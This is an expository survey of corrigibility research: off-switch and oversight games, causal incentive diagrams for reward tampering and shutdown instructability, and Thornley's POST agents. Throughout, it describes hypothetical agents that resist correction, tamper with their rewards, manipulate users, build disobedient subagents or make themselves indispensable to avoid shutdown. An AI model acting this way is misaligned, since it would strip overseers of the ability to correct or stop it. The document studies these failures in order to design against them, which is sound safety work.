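*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a programming mistake can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference the robot doesn't know. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign in the reward function, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The faulty robot therefore loses 50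 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. The human can't gain more than 2 in any of the other cases, so they would do better not to use the robot.

Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a route avoids the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it, because it assumes the human wants the risky action and would press the button only by mistake.

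Errors in the prior have the same effect. Suppose that, in the example where U is 10 or −10, a programmer's mistake makes the robot certain that U is 10. If the robot allows for a 1 per cent chance of human error, it values waiting at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it acts even when U is actually −10. Carey argues that an off switch is most necessary when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, so it should depend on as little of the system as possible. If a small, verified module enforced shutdown, shutdown would depend on that module being correct rather than on the agent's whole model of human preferences. Carey also warns that a check for one type of modelling error, such as the check Milli and colleagues propose, leaves the agent exposed to other types.

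### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows the exact value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the robot each observe only part of the situation. They still share the same goal, and the human is perfectly rational.

Suppose a human wants to delete some files, and only the human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot has a piece of code for the job, and only the robot knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

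| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0 when asked, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so even a robot with exactly the right goal sometimes acts without asking a rational human.

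Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, there is an optimal arrangement in which the robot always defers, and that if the human's observations add nothing to what the robot knows, there is one in which the robot never defers (Proposition 4.3). The first result explains why deferring always worked in the original game.

It would be natural to expect a robot to defer more as the human learns more, but the opposite can happen. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems and two types of code:

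| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

A human who can see only the first digit of the version number can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The robot then does best to ask every time, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the whole number, the robot does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The human can then infer from a question that the robot has code B, and refuse in the one case that would be disastrous. The average payoff rises to 4/3, although the robot defers half as often.

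Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send messages if it doesn't have enough different ones to describe everything it observes. In one construction, a single extra message changes the robot from always asking to almost never asking. But if the robot can describe its observations in full, it can always defer without loss.

Bypassing the human does little harm in these games because the robot and the human share a goal. Still, the results make deference harder to interpret, because a robot that rarely asks may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right one and be using its questions efficiently. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't draw any conclusion from being asked. Then extra information can make the outcome worse, so the robot might benefit from keeping the human less informed.

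### Games about when to oversee an agent

Asking carries no penalty in any of these games, but people who supervise a real agent have limited time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a repeated game in which supervision does carry a penalty. A trained agent, which is not modified, proposes an action at each step. A control layer decides whether to "play", which carries out the proposal, or "ask". At the same time, the human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the human oversees.

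Their first theorem shows that the layer never benefits from more autonomy at the human's expense, under two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that when either player changes its own policy, its value changes by exactly as much as a shared function Φ, the potential. The second is that asking the human less often doesn't reduce the part of the human's value that Φ leaves out. If the layer gains 3 by switching from asking to playing in some state, Φ also rises by 3, so the human gains at least 3.

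The simplest way to satisfy the assumptions is to give both players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their experiments. The theorem is then trivial, because anything that helps one player helps the other equally. The designers' main task is to write a shared reward that correctly identifies unsafe actions. The reward in *The Oversight Game* subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing.

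Theorem 2 covers this shared reward and assumes that some pair of policies never takes an unsafe action. The lowest-cost such pair is then an equilibrium among safe policies, meaning that neither player can lower the cost by changing its own policy without causing an unsafe action. Theorem 3 limits the total loss in task performance to ε/(1 − γ) if each correction reduces performance by at most ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, for example, the total loss is at most 1.

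The game can also have unsafe equilibria. Suppose the proposed action is unsafe, the penalty is 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Layer plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Layer asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the layer to ask and the human to oversee. But if the layer plays and the human trusts, either one would lose 0.1 by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Independent learners in such a game are guaranteed to approach some equilibrium, but not necessarily the safe one.

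The players did reach it in Overman and Bayati's experiment. The agent had learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava on its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the players ended up asking and overseeing on about 28 per cent of steps. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the layer and one as the human, on 144 office-style tasks, and safety violations fell again. They had built these tasks so that asking and overseeing together always prevented harm. This second experiment therefore tests whether the two models can learn to coordinate, but not whether a real supervisor would make good corrections.

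Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on both sides. The robot knows whether its proposal is sound, and the human knows how much each outcome matters. The game is a contextual bandit, so an action in one round doesn't affect the physical situation in the next.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that could take an item from a high shelf. Taking it is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if the shelf is about to collapse. The robot's sensors show that it will collapse, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance at 30 per cent. To the operator, the action is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator would approve it if asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot takes the item without asking and the shelf collapses.

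If both sides understood that the robot asks only about dangerous proposals, the operator would stop the robot whenever it asked. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator has the preferences described above. Asking under this arrangement then gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 over never asking. It is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 12 per cent, whatever the operator believes about the shelf. An operator who ignores what a question means will intervene only if they already think the chance of a collapse is above about 34 per cent. If the robot's estimate is above 12 per cent but the operator's is below 34 per cent, there are cases where the robot knows about the danger and shutdown would help, but nobody prevents the harm.

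Tong identifies two ways this problem may shrink over repeated rounds. The operator may become more suspicious after seeing bad outcomes, or the robot may accept a loss by asking now so that the operator will oversee it in the next round. Neither helps with the first dangerous proposal, and the analysis of repeated play is only partial.

### Five utilities in order of priority

In all these games, the robot defers only when it expects to achieve more by deferring. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a goal that outranks the task. Nayebi first argues that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a certain type. In these environments, shutdown gives a reward of 0 forever, some catastrophes carry a positive reward, and the agent can permanently replace its reward with a much higher constant. An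 agent that counts rewards under its altered goal, such as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, has reason to make that replacement, but their realistic agent would judge the change by its present goal.

Nayebi's agent has five separate utility functions, or "heads", in a version of Garber and colleagues' game where the agent can also send messages. Each head has its own requirements:

| Head | What it measures | What it depends on |
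|---|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | The agent can tell which actions need approval, and waiting is possible |
| 2. Switch access | A penalty for any change in the chance that the switch works | The agent predicts correctly how its actions affect the switch |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | Someone has defined when each message is true |
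| 4. Caution | A penalty for changing a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing | The measures cover the side effects that matter |
| 5. Task | The ordinary goal | The task utility never exceeds a known bound B in size |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the heads. Nayebi calls the order lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower head can make up for a loss on a higher one. Because every head has a limited range, large enough differences between the weights can enforce the most important of these priorities. With B = 1 and a smallest possible caution penalty of 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The agent loses 2 × 10 = 20 on the first head if it acts without permission. It could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, a total of 19. This comparison leaves out switch access because it assumes that waiting doesn't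 damage the switch.

By Theorem 1, in a single round, an agent with suitable weights always waits when it can, keeps the switch working, sends only true messages, avoids the caution penalty and otherwise pursues its task. Under the rules of the game, it then stops if the human refuses. The result doesn't depend on how rational the human is or on who knows more, so the agent also waits in the cases where Garber and colleagues' robot wouldn't. In the file example, an agent that always waits without sending a message earns an average of 1 instead of 1.75. But if it truthfully reports the type of code, the human can choose correctly every time and the average is 2.

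The agent loses more by waiting when the human has poor judgement. With U equal to 10 or −10 and a human who is wrong half the time, waiting has an expected value of 1 and acting 2, but this agent still waits. The self-driving car would likewise have to wait for the toddler's permission. Nayebi's theorem guarantees deference whatever the agent believes about human preferences, but this is the unconditional deference that Milli and colleagues advise against in the long run.

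Deference doesn't ensure a good outcome either. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. A further result shows that people benefit on average if the human always refuses an action that looks worse than shutdown, given what they know, and if shutdown isn't harmful on average. The truthfulness head gives only limited help with the first assumption, because an agent can mislead someone by choosing which true statements to make.

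Theorem 2 allows for errors in a single round. Let ε be the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. The probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or incurs a caution penalty is then at most

ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the three Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the conditions. For the weights above, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the bound is 3.2ε. If both types of error are 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the agent could fail up to 16 per cent of the time, although the total utility has a range of 46 and an error of 0.01 is tiny by comparison. Scaling up all the weights would widen the margins, but it would also magnify any error in the heads.

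Theorem 3 extends the approach to many steps and to agents that create other agents. It bounds the probability of a safety violation if each head has a small mean-squared error and the agent plans nearly optimally. A head can have a low average error in training and still be badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Nayebi acknowledges that the main remaining problem is learning accurate heads, which depends on how well the training data cover the situations the agent will face.

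An attacker might also alter the agent after its designers have finished. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. An altered agent could run a program in the background and disobey only if that program stops, so an algorithm that could always predict disobedience could also determine whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. A particular agent may still be verifiable, especially if its designers built it to be easy to check. Nayebi also describes a class of cases in which an auditor can use a randomised test to certify safety efficiently over a fixed, finite number of steps, and can prove the result to others without revealing the agent's private details.

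## Causal definitions of reward tampering and of obeying shutdown

Nayebi's guarantees depend on how large the rewards are and how accurately the agent has learned them. A designer who knows neither can still sometimes rule out an incentive by drawing a graph of what influences what and tracing the paths from the agent's decision to its reward.

### Reading incentives from a graph

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, whose sum it maximises; and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents direct influence. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

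Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Its only decision is which posts to show. They can attract clicks directly or by changing the user's opinions:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

Suppose mild posts leave the user calm and get clicks 50 per cent of the time. Polarising posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on them 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a calm user. The system therefore shows polarising posts. To test whether it gains by changing opinions, we can keep the polarising posts but set the user's opinions to what they would have been after mild ones, so that the user stays calm. The click rate falls from 70 to 40 per cent, so the change of opinion is part of how the system earns its utility.

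An instrumental control incentive generalises this test. The agent has one on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U with X set to the value it would take under d] ≠ E[U]

while everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. By Theorem 18, a graph with one decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

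Both halves of the path matter. An earlier definition required only that the agent would gain if it could set X at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way of doing so.

Without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If calm and angry users clicked equally often, the recommender would gain nothing by making people angry, although the graph would be the same.

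The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Mild posts would then score 50 and polarising ones 40, and no causal path to the reward would run through the user's changed opinions. The posts might still change opinions as a side effect, which the definition does not cover.

In the off-switch example from the first section, a path runs from the agent's decision through the state of the switch to the agent's reward. Utility indifference removes the incentive to influence the shutdown instruction, but an agent also needs a reason to respond to it. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. If knowing whether the button has been pressed doesn't help the agent earn its reward, some optimal policy doesn't respond to the button.

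### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies these diagrams to the process that produces an agent's reward. A reward function is usually a program that reads data about the world and returns a number. An agent can tamper with the program, with the feedback people use to update it, or with its inputs. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to change the program that sets its score. A self-driving car might tamper with inputs by exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. Exploiting a mistake in a reward function without changing the function or distorting its inputs is not tampering.

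The main example is a grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function they installed gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two special tiles, each of which reverses the sign of one number.

A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so it makes both numbers positive and collects everything. One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, is current-reward-function optimisation. The agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now. If Rₖ is the function in force at step k, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow step 0, the two objectives are

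Standard: R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

Current function: R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + R₀(s₃) + …

An agent of the second type gains nothing merely by making a later reward function return higher rewards. But it will later choose actions by whatever reward function it has then, so its plans can change midway. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent accounts for the change when it plans, like the realistic agent, which rewrites itself only if doing so serves its present goal. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will keep its present reward function, much like the ignorant agent.

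Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the agent earns its reward on every step that remains after it has delivered what it wants. Walking past the user leaves 10 such steps and walking round leaves 8. Walking past the user and then stepping on the rock tile, so that rocks and diamonds both earn +1, leaves 7. The agents value these plans as follows, and the last column gives the reward the designers intended, diamonds minus rocks, for the plan each agent chooses:

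| Agent | Past the user | Round the user | Past the user, then the tile | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 16 | 21 | −7 |
| TI-considering | −10 | 16 | 7 | −16 |
| TI-ignoring | 20 | 16 | 14 | 10 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that after a correction it would deliver the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1 per step, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Judging its future behavior by its current reward function keeps its goal stable but also makes it resist correction.

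The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver two rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the quickest route. The user corrects it on the way and it delivers the diamond instead, so its planning is inconsistent. If it had delivered the rocks before the correction, it would have to take them out again. It also has no reason to seek correction, so if the route that avoids the user were quicker, it would take that one.

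Everitt and colleagues say the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let people change it. They suggest that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring.

Their claims assume that certain arrows are missing from the graph. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world rather than its own later contents. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

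An agent could also plan for corrections without resisting them if its actions had no effect on which goal it expects to learn. CIRL agents meet this condition, so they have no incentive to falsify the user's feedback. They may still have an incentive to seek more feedback, which they could get by forcefully interrogating the user. The designers also have to specify how feedback relates to preferences, since the agent never observes the true reward and can't learn this relationship from data. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent learns its goal in this way but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. People could then replace the learning process if it went wrong.

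None of this stops the car with the faulty GPS, because its current reward function would also accept the false reading. To address this, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal to calculate rewards from the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations. If an agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, a function that counts diamonds in the image gives it a reward, but a function based on the agent's beliefs does not, provided that the agent knows the picture is fake and the function interprets those beliefs correctly.

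Further training can change how the agent represents its beliefs. Its model might encode 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards, which would reverse what a fixed reward function encourages. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to prevent updates to its model of the world, while a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to do so.

### The shutdown problem as a diagram

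Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the same kind of graph to define what it takes for a person to be able to stop an agent safely. Their shutdown problem contains the path

first decision → request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The agent's first decision covers everything it does before the person can ask it to stop, and its second is its response. Shutdown is a separate node because an agent can try to stop and fail, for instance if it has created other agents that keep running. The system counts as shut down only when those agents have stopped too.

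In their main example, a chatbot that maximises conversation time talks to a user who is equally likely to want the conversation or not. It can manipulate the user, which reverses the user's request, and it can obey the request or do the opposite. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who wants to talk and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0:

| Chatbot's policy | User wants to talk | User doesn't | Average |
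|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Never stops | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The second policy follows every request and still harms the user on average, so obedience isn't enough. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if something outside the model set the request to "shut down", the system would be certain to shut down.
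- Vigilance: the person is certain to request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent proceed is worth less than shutting it down.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting down is at least 0, the level that counts as neutral.

Vigilance depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, so the same policy can be shutdown instructable with one supervisor but not another. The definition allows extra shutdown requests, which fits Thorstad's decision to drop the ban on causing them.

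### Why the three conditions protect the user

A shutdown-instructable policy gives the user an expected utility of at least 0 (Proposition 6). The proof divides the user's possible observations into two groups. In the first, letting the agent proceed looks worse than shutdown, so a vigilant user asks it to stop and an obedient agent does, which gives the user the value of shutdown. In the second, proceeding is worth at least as much as shutdown. Averaged over both groups, the policy does at least as well as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

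Suppose letting an agent run is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30, the person can tell which, and shutting down is worth 0. When all three conditions hold, the average value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If the person never asks the agent to shut down, or the agent never obeys, the average is ½ × 10 − ½ × 30 = −10.

Now suppose the agent has taken over the electricity grid, so that shutting it down is worth −40. The person lets it run even in the bad case, because −30 is better than −40. The average is −10 again, even though the person is vigilant and the agent would obey. The caution condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable in this way.

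A person who can't tell the two cases apart can still be vigilant. Running the agent is worth −10 on average and shutting it down is worth 0, so they should always ask it to stop, which gets them 0 instead of 5. The guarantee still holds when the person has poor information, but the agent is less useful.

This result is compatible with Nayebi's proof that a corrigible agent can be harmful, because Nayebi's definition of corrigibility doesn't require a vigilant human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates Carey and Everitt's three conditions for a more general game and notes that they are sufficient but not necessary for human benefit.

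The chatbot that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they ask shows that these conditions aren't necessary. Carey and Everitt call it shutdown aligned because it stops whenever it should, though not because anyone asked. It relies on being right about what the user wants, and a user who only wanted to be obeyed would be better off with it switched off. By Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would leave the person at least as well off as shutdown under any change to their preferences and behaviour that didn't make them less vigilant.

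Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the combined result is better than shutdown, a vigilant person has no need to stop the agent. Soares and colleagues' informal definition of corrigibility forbids attempts to manipulate people, regardless of the benefits. Carey and Everitt defined shutdown instructability by behaviour partly because people can test behaviour without inspecting the agent's intentions.

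### Four algorithms

Carey and Everitt then ask when existing methods produce such a policy. Proposition 16 covers utility indifference, which pays the agent to be neutral about a shutdown request. It has four conditions:

1. Any first decision that is best for the normal goal, given that no request comes, leaves the person vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the agent is still able to obey the requests it might receive.
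3. Whatever the agent does, a request has some chance of coming and some chance of not coming.
4. Shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0 under every policy.

If the penalty for continuing to run after a shutdown request is large enough, the resulting policy is weakly shutdown instructable, meaning the agent obeys the requests that actually occur. The method produces only the willingness to obey, because conditions 1 and 4 assume vigilance and caution, and condition 2 assumes that obedience is possible.

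Condition 2 fails when an indifferent agent builds a disobedient subagent, such as the construction machinery in Soares and colleagues' example. When the shutdown request comes, the agent can stop itself, but the machines keep running. In the diagram, no choice for the second decision then leads to shutdown.

Causal indifference, Taylor's method of evaluating both cases as if an outside intervention had set the button, adds the two scores together. For the construction software, no compensation cancels the penalty of 1,000 for machines that keep running:

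Software that obeys: 10 + 0 = 10

Software that ignores the button: 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99

The agent therefore writes obedient software. Proposition 17 requires only that some obedient policy exists, and that the policies this method selects are cautious and keep the person vigilant.

Both methods can fail to ensure vigilance. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, the agent earns a small bonus for manipulating a user, and half of the users who want it off then fail to say so. Neither method counts the effect of manipulation on the user's request, so the agent takes the bonus, while still obeying every request it receives. Suppose half of all users want it to run and gain 1 from it, while the others lose 4 if it keeps running. The average outcome for users is then ½ × 1 − ¼ × 4 = −½, compared with ½ without manipulation.

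A CIRL agent has a reason to keep the user informed, because it is trying to learn what they want. But in Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the user brings a small benefit and distorts their answers in a regular way. An agent that thinks it knows the distortion manipulates the user and decodes the answers, and it misreads them if it is wrong about the distortion.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, constrained optimisation, maximises the task reward among only those policies that meet all three conditions.

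| Algorithm | What it needs | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The four conditions above | Weak shutdown instructability |
| Causal indifference | An obedient policy exists; the chosen policies ensure vigilance and caution | Shutdown instructability |
| CIRL | The agent can control shutdown and knows the person's preferences and observations; the person makes no unnecessary requests | Shutdown alignment |
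| Constrained optimisation | A policy that meets the three conditions exists, and the algorithm can recognise it | Shutdown instructability |

### What a designer has to know

Constrained optimisation is correct by definition, but the designer has to define vigilance and caution, and both definitions refer to the person's true utility function. Corrigibility was supposed to help when the designer's version of that function is wrong. A designer who had the true function could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown request.

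Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the conditions without full knowledge of people's values. For vigilance, they suggest AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents that explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying by examining a model's internals. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1.

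Obedience doesn't depend on the person's values, but someone still has to define shutdown. Stopping everything at once could be dangerous, for instance if the agent runs an electricity network. Carey and Everitt's ideal is that the agent stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly.

The designer also needs the right graph. This may be feasible for a reward function, since the designers decide what goes into it, but it is harder for a system's effects on its users. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) gives this difficulty as one reason few researchers had used incentive diagrams in practical experiments. Most leading AI systems did not contain an explicit causal model, and whatever they had learned about cause and effect was spread across their weights, where designers could not easily read it.

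Even a correct graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. To measure that, a designer would have to estimate quantities such as how many clicks polarising posts would get if the user held the opinions that mild posts would have produced. Nobody can observe this combination directly, so any estimate needs further assumptions.

Most of the theory also covers only one agent making one decision. Carey extends the method for ruling out incentives to settings with several decisions, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes causal games as a basis for extending it to several agents. Modelling several agents matters for shutdown because a supervisor who knows the agent's policy may respond to it strategically. The agent could then influence the supervisor through a path missing from the original graph, and so could have an incentive that the graph seemed to rule out.

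## Changing what the agent prefers about how long it runs

Most of the designs so far start with an agent that prefers to keep running, then compensate it for shutdown or limit its ability to resist. Designers could instead train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs, to prefer being off, or to avoid anything unfamiliar, including new ways of interfering with its off switch.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

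Thornley's shutdown theorems imply that a useful agent with complete preferences will often have a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in one particular way. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is the number of steps for which the agent runs. An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) meets two conditions:

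- It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

The fact-discovering agent from the earlier section shows how this avoids the theorems. With complete preferences, it could lack a preference between the short and the long life in at most six of the 36 pairs. A POST agent chooses at random in all 36, because adding a fact to one of the lives doesn't create a preference. Thornley calls this insensitivity a preferential gap.

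### Why the agent would leave its off switch alone

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run under either option. The chance of early shutdown might be 1 per cent if the agent resists and 99 per cent if it allows shutdown, but early and later shutdown are possible in both cases. A competent agent would not rule out either, because it could never revise a probability of exactly zero, whatever it observed.

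Together with three further conditions, POST implies that the agent prefers one lottery to another only if both allow the same trajectory lengths. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, someone with no preference between ice-cream flavours has no reason to bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks one.

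Together these conditions imply Neutrality. Suppose the same lengths are possible under two options. If the agent considers one option at least as good as the other given each length, and better given some length, it always chooses that option, regardless of how the options change the probabilities of the lengths.

Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely:

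| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because that gives it one more paperclip for either length. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is better for each length. The proof also assumes that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Thornley expects the first condition to hold almost always, because resisting uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could spend on its goal.

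### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later (Exploit), or nothing now and $3 on the next step if it is still running (Invest). Exploit is better for a one-step run and Invest for a two-step run. To cover such cases, Thornley derives Neutrality+, by which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

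Here X₁ is what option X leads to if the run lasts one step, and u₁ is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. An ordinary expected-utility calculation would multiply each term by the probability of that run length under that option. This sum leaves those probabilities out, so the agent has no reason to change them. In the example, Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3 and Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

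The derivation requires a common scale for the separate utility functions. Designers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between gaining a dollar in a short run and gaining one in a long run, when both lengths are equally likely. The agent is then indifferent to moving utility from one length to the other. Suppose Invest has utility 0 in a short run and 3 in a long run, written (0, 3), and Exploit has (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to a lottery that makes both lengths equally likely and has utilities (0, 2.5). It is indifferent between that lottery and one with the same probabilities and utilities (1.2, 1.3), which moves 1.2 from the long run to the short one. By Neutrality again, it prefers this second lottery to Exploit. Transitivity then implies that it prefers Invest to Exploit.

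A neutral+ agent behaves like one that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. Designers can choose the scale to make it plan as if any given run length were more or less likely. Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's designs, whose agents plan as if they will never be shut down.

However, the agent doesn't adjust these weights when the evidence changes. If the chance of early shutdown rose from 1 to 99 per cent, investing would earn the user 3 cents on average instead of $2.97. The agent would still invest, even though Exploit earns $1 either way.

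### Cases where a neutral agent may still cause trouble

A neutral agent can block its off switch by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of the button. Thornley recommends giving people several independent ways to shut the agent down.

The agent may also resist shutdown deliberately if the length of its run is evidence of its abilities. Suppose surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips on its second step. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips in a short run and 10 in a long one, compared with 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown. If the agent weighs both lengths equally, it resists, because the total for resisting is 10 and the total for allowing shutdown is 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting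 and would almost always fail.

Neutral agents also manage the news, like the agent with Soares and colleagues' correction term. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent will earn $2 over its first two steps whatever the result of a coin toss. After a bad result, it runs for a third step and earns nothing more. After a good result, people will probably shut it down before the third step, but it would earn another $3 if it kept running. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will make this shutdown less likely. The robot raises the average earnings of three-step runs from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of those runs follow a good result. If the agent gives equal weight to two-step and three-step runs, it builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents.

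If the agent waits until after the toss, it won't resist, because resisting would then leave it worse off at either length. Thornley therefore expects trouble only where the agent can commit itself in advance without giving up much, and suggests making such commitments require it to give up more. Thornley also acknowledges a concern that the pattern of preferences behind this behaviour could lead the agent to change those preferences.

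A neutral agent can be reckless too. Suppose it can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Early shutdown is 99 per cent likely if it steals and 1 per cent likely if it works. The agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not it is shut down early, and the user ends up with $3 on average instead of $100. Thornley points out that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to avoid crime, which they couldn't do if it resisted shutdown.

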